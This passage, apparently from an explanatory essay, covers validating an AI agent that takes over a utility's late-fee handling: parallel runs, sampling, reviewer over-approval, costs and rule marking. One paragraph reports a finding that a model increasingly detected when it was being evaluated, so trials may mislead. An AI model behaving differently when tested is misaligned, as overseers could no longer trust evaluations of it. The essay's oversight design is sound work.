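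The run has to be long enough to include rare cases. For an exception that affects one case in 1,000 at random, about 3,000 cases give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Floods don't arrive at random, so even a million cases from a dry year may not include one. The company can instead replay the accounts from its last flood, giving the agent only what was on record on each day. Replays are also the best way to measure what share of exceptions the agent spots, because staff can identify the exceptional cases afterwards.

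A trial can mislead if the agent behaves differently when tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting that it was being evaluated. A parallel run on real accounts, in the normal billing software, gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented test would. The checks should continue after the agent takes over.

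Reviewers can start with the cases in which the agent and the old process disagree, but they also need to check cases in which the two agree, because both can be wrong. An agent working from LF-1 and the old program will agree on every account that is exactly 30 days late, and if the manual is right, both will be wrong every time. Even when the result is right, the agent may not have told the customer something the law requires, as the *CXBench* results show, so reviewers need to read the conversation as well as the outcome.

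Comparing the two processes can miss more errors than it finds. If they agree on 9,700 of 10,000 cases and 2% of those shared results are wrong, the comparison misses 194 errors and flags only 300 cases in total.

A simple random sample finds common errors and misses rare ones. Each month, thirty of the utility's 100,000 accounts have the bereavement waiver, so a random sample of 300 accounts would usually contain none of them. Sampling by rule makes more sense. The reviewers could check all thirty waivers, a few dozen accounts on either side of the 30-day threshold, some type S accounts, and a random selection of the rest.

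### Reviewers who approve too readily

All of this depends on reviewers reading each proposal carefully. A reviewer who has accepted 200 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and rejecting it takes more effort than approving it. Expertise reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. In the evaluation that Lahiri describes, automated checks found three specifications that human labelers had mislabeled and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies that they had missed.

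Reviewers who approve too many wrong proposals can undo the benefit of a better agent. In the earlier example, an agent that spots 95% of the exceptions escalates 475 of them. Suppose it attaches a proposed answer to each, every proposal wrongly applies the general rule, and reviewers approve 30% of them. Total errors then rise from 120 to about 260. An agent that spots only 80% of the exceptions makes fewer errors, 195, if its reviewers make no mistakes on the cases it escalates.

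In Sedigin and colleagues' system, approvals without edits also become calibration data for the model that scores the rules, which is meant to reduce the number people have to review. This saves time if reviewers are careful, but if they approve rules without reading them, the calibration still counts those approvals as evidence that the rules were correct. Reviewers then see fewer doubtful rules, which makes the problem harder to detect.

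An institution can measure how often reviewers miss wrong proposals by planting some. If it puts 40 cases with known wrong proposals in the queue and reviewers catch 28, they are missing about 30%. It can also have reviewers decide some cases before they see the agent's proposal. This takes longer, but it shows whether they would have reached the same answer alone. When reviewers approve rules rather than cases, asking them to cite each rule's source of authority helps a little, because they can't cite one without looking for it.

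### Whether corrections cancel the savings

Suppose clerks handle the 10,000 cases at $20 per case and get 1% of them wrong. At $400 per error, the clerks cost $240,000 in total. The agent that spots 80% of the exceptions costs $86,000, so the company saves $154,000 minus the cost of running the agent.

The savings shrink as errors become more expensive, because this agent makes 195 errors and the clerks make 100. At about $2,000 an error, the agent and the clerks cost the same. A wrongly refused benefit that leads to an appeal could easily cost that much, and more if the claimant's losses count. At $2,000 an error, an agent that spots 95% of the exceptions would cost about $250,000, compared with $400,000 for the clerks.

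How quickly somebody finds an error also matters. Suppose one wrong rule affects 500 customers. If the company finds the error within a week, it can correct the rule and refund everyone in a batch for much less than $400 each. If nobody notices for three years, some customers will have moved, and others will have paid the fee and lost trust in the company.

Validating 5,500 rules, roughly the number that the programs in Kalohia's study might contain, costs $110,000 at $20 a rule. Savings of $154,000 per 10,000 cases would cover this after about 7,000 cases, which a large institution might handle in a day. But disputes that need a lawyer cost far more than $20 each, and the institution must pay part of the expense again whenever the law or the software changes. For a small program with many odd rules and few cases, keeping the clerks may be cheaper.

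### The late fee, rule by rule

The utility's four oddities end up with different marks and different instructions for the agent.

| Oddity | Mark | Who decides | What the agent does until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee on day 30 | Disputed | The billing manager, as owner of the fee policy | Charges nothing on day 30 |
| Type S exemption | Unexplained | Management, after asking the regulator | Keeps existing exemptions and escalates any request for a new one |
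| Postcode 99999 | Waiver confirmed once the billing manager approves it, postcode check still needed | The billing manager | Never overwrites 99999, and asks when a bereavement is unclear |
| Flood relief | Absent from the extracted rules, so added by hand as unexplained | Whoever can set the limits of the supervisors' discretion | Holds fees on the streets that supervisors list |

The default for day 30 should be to charge no fee, because wrongly charging nothing loses the company $30, while wrongly starting to charge means dealing with customers who have paid on that day for years. The billing manager needs to answer only once, and the answer should go into both the program and the manual. If the manager keeps the extra day, the record should cite that decision as its authority.

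The agent should ask about rules before cases, as Type S illustrates. About 20 of these accounts are late each month, with $3 at stake in each, so reviewing every one would cost $400 a month to protect $60. One letter to the regulator might settle them all. The instruction about new exemptions is weaker than it looks, because a household that qualifies for a social tariff may not know to request one. Until the company has an answer, clerks should keep opening the accounts.

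The postcode needs the most careful marking, because LF-3 combines a purpose the company probably wants with a mechanism nobody would design today. An analyst who knows that 99999 isn't a real postcode might mark the whole rule obsolete. Google Cloud's tool would then leave it out of the new specification, and thirty bereaved customers a month would start paying late fees. The analyst should first split the rule into the waiver, which can be confirmed now, and the postcode check, which should stay until the company has a proper waiver code, has moved the existing accounts to it, and has warned anyone who counts accounts with the old postcode.

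The agent also has to recognize a bereavement. If a caller mentions that her husband used to handle the bills, the chance that he has died is well above the 5% threshold. The agent can ask her, which takes almost no time, and should escalate to a supervisor only if her answer leaves the policy unclear, as it would for an ex-husband.

For flood relief, the agent needs to know which streets flooded as well as the rule. After a flood, a supervisor could enter the affected streets, and the agent could hold the fees there until somebody approves the relief, perhaps for 200 accounts in one decision. If no list of streets has arrived and several customers mention water in the house, the agent should ask whether there has been a flood. It should also ask about a wildfire, for which there is no practice to follow and the company hasn't yet decided what to do.

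With these instructions, and a parallel run that bears them out, the agent could take over late fees on existing accounts.
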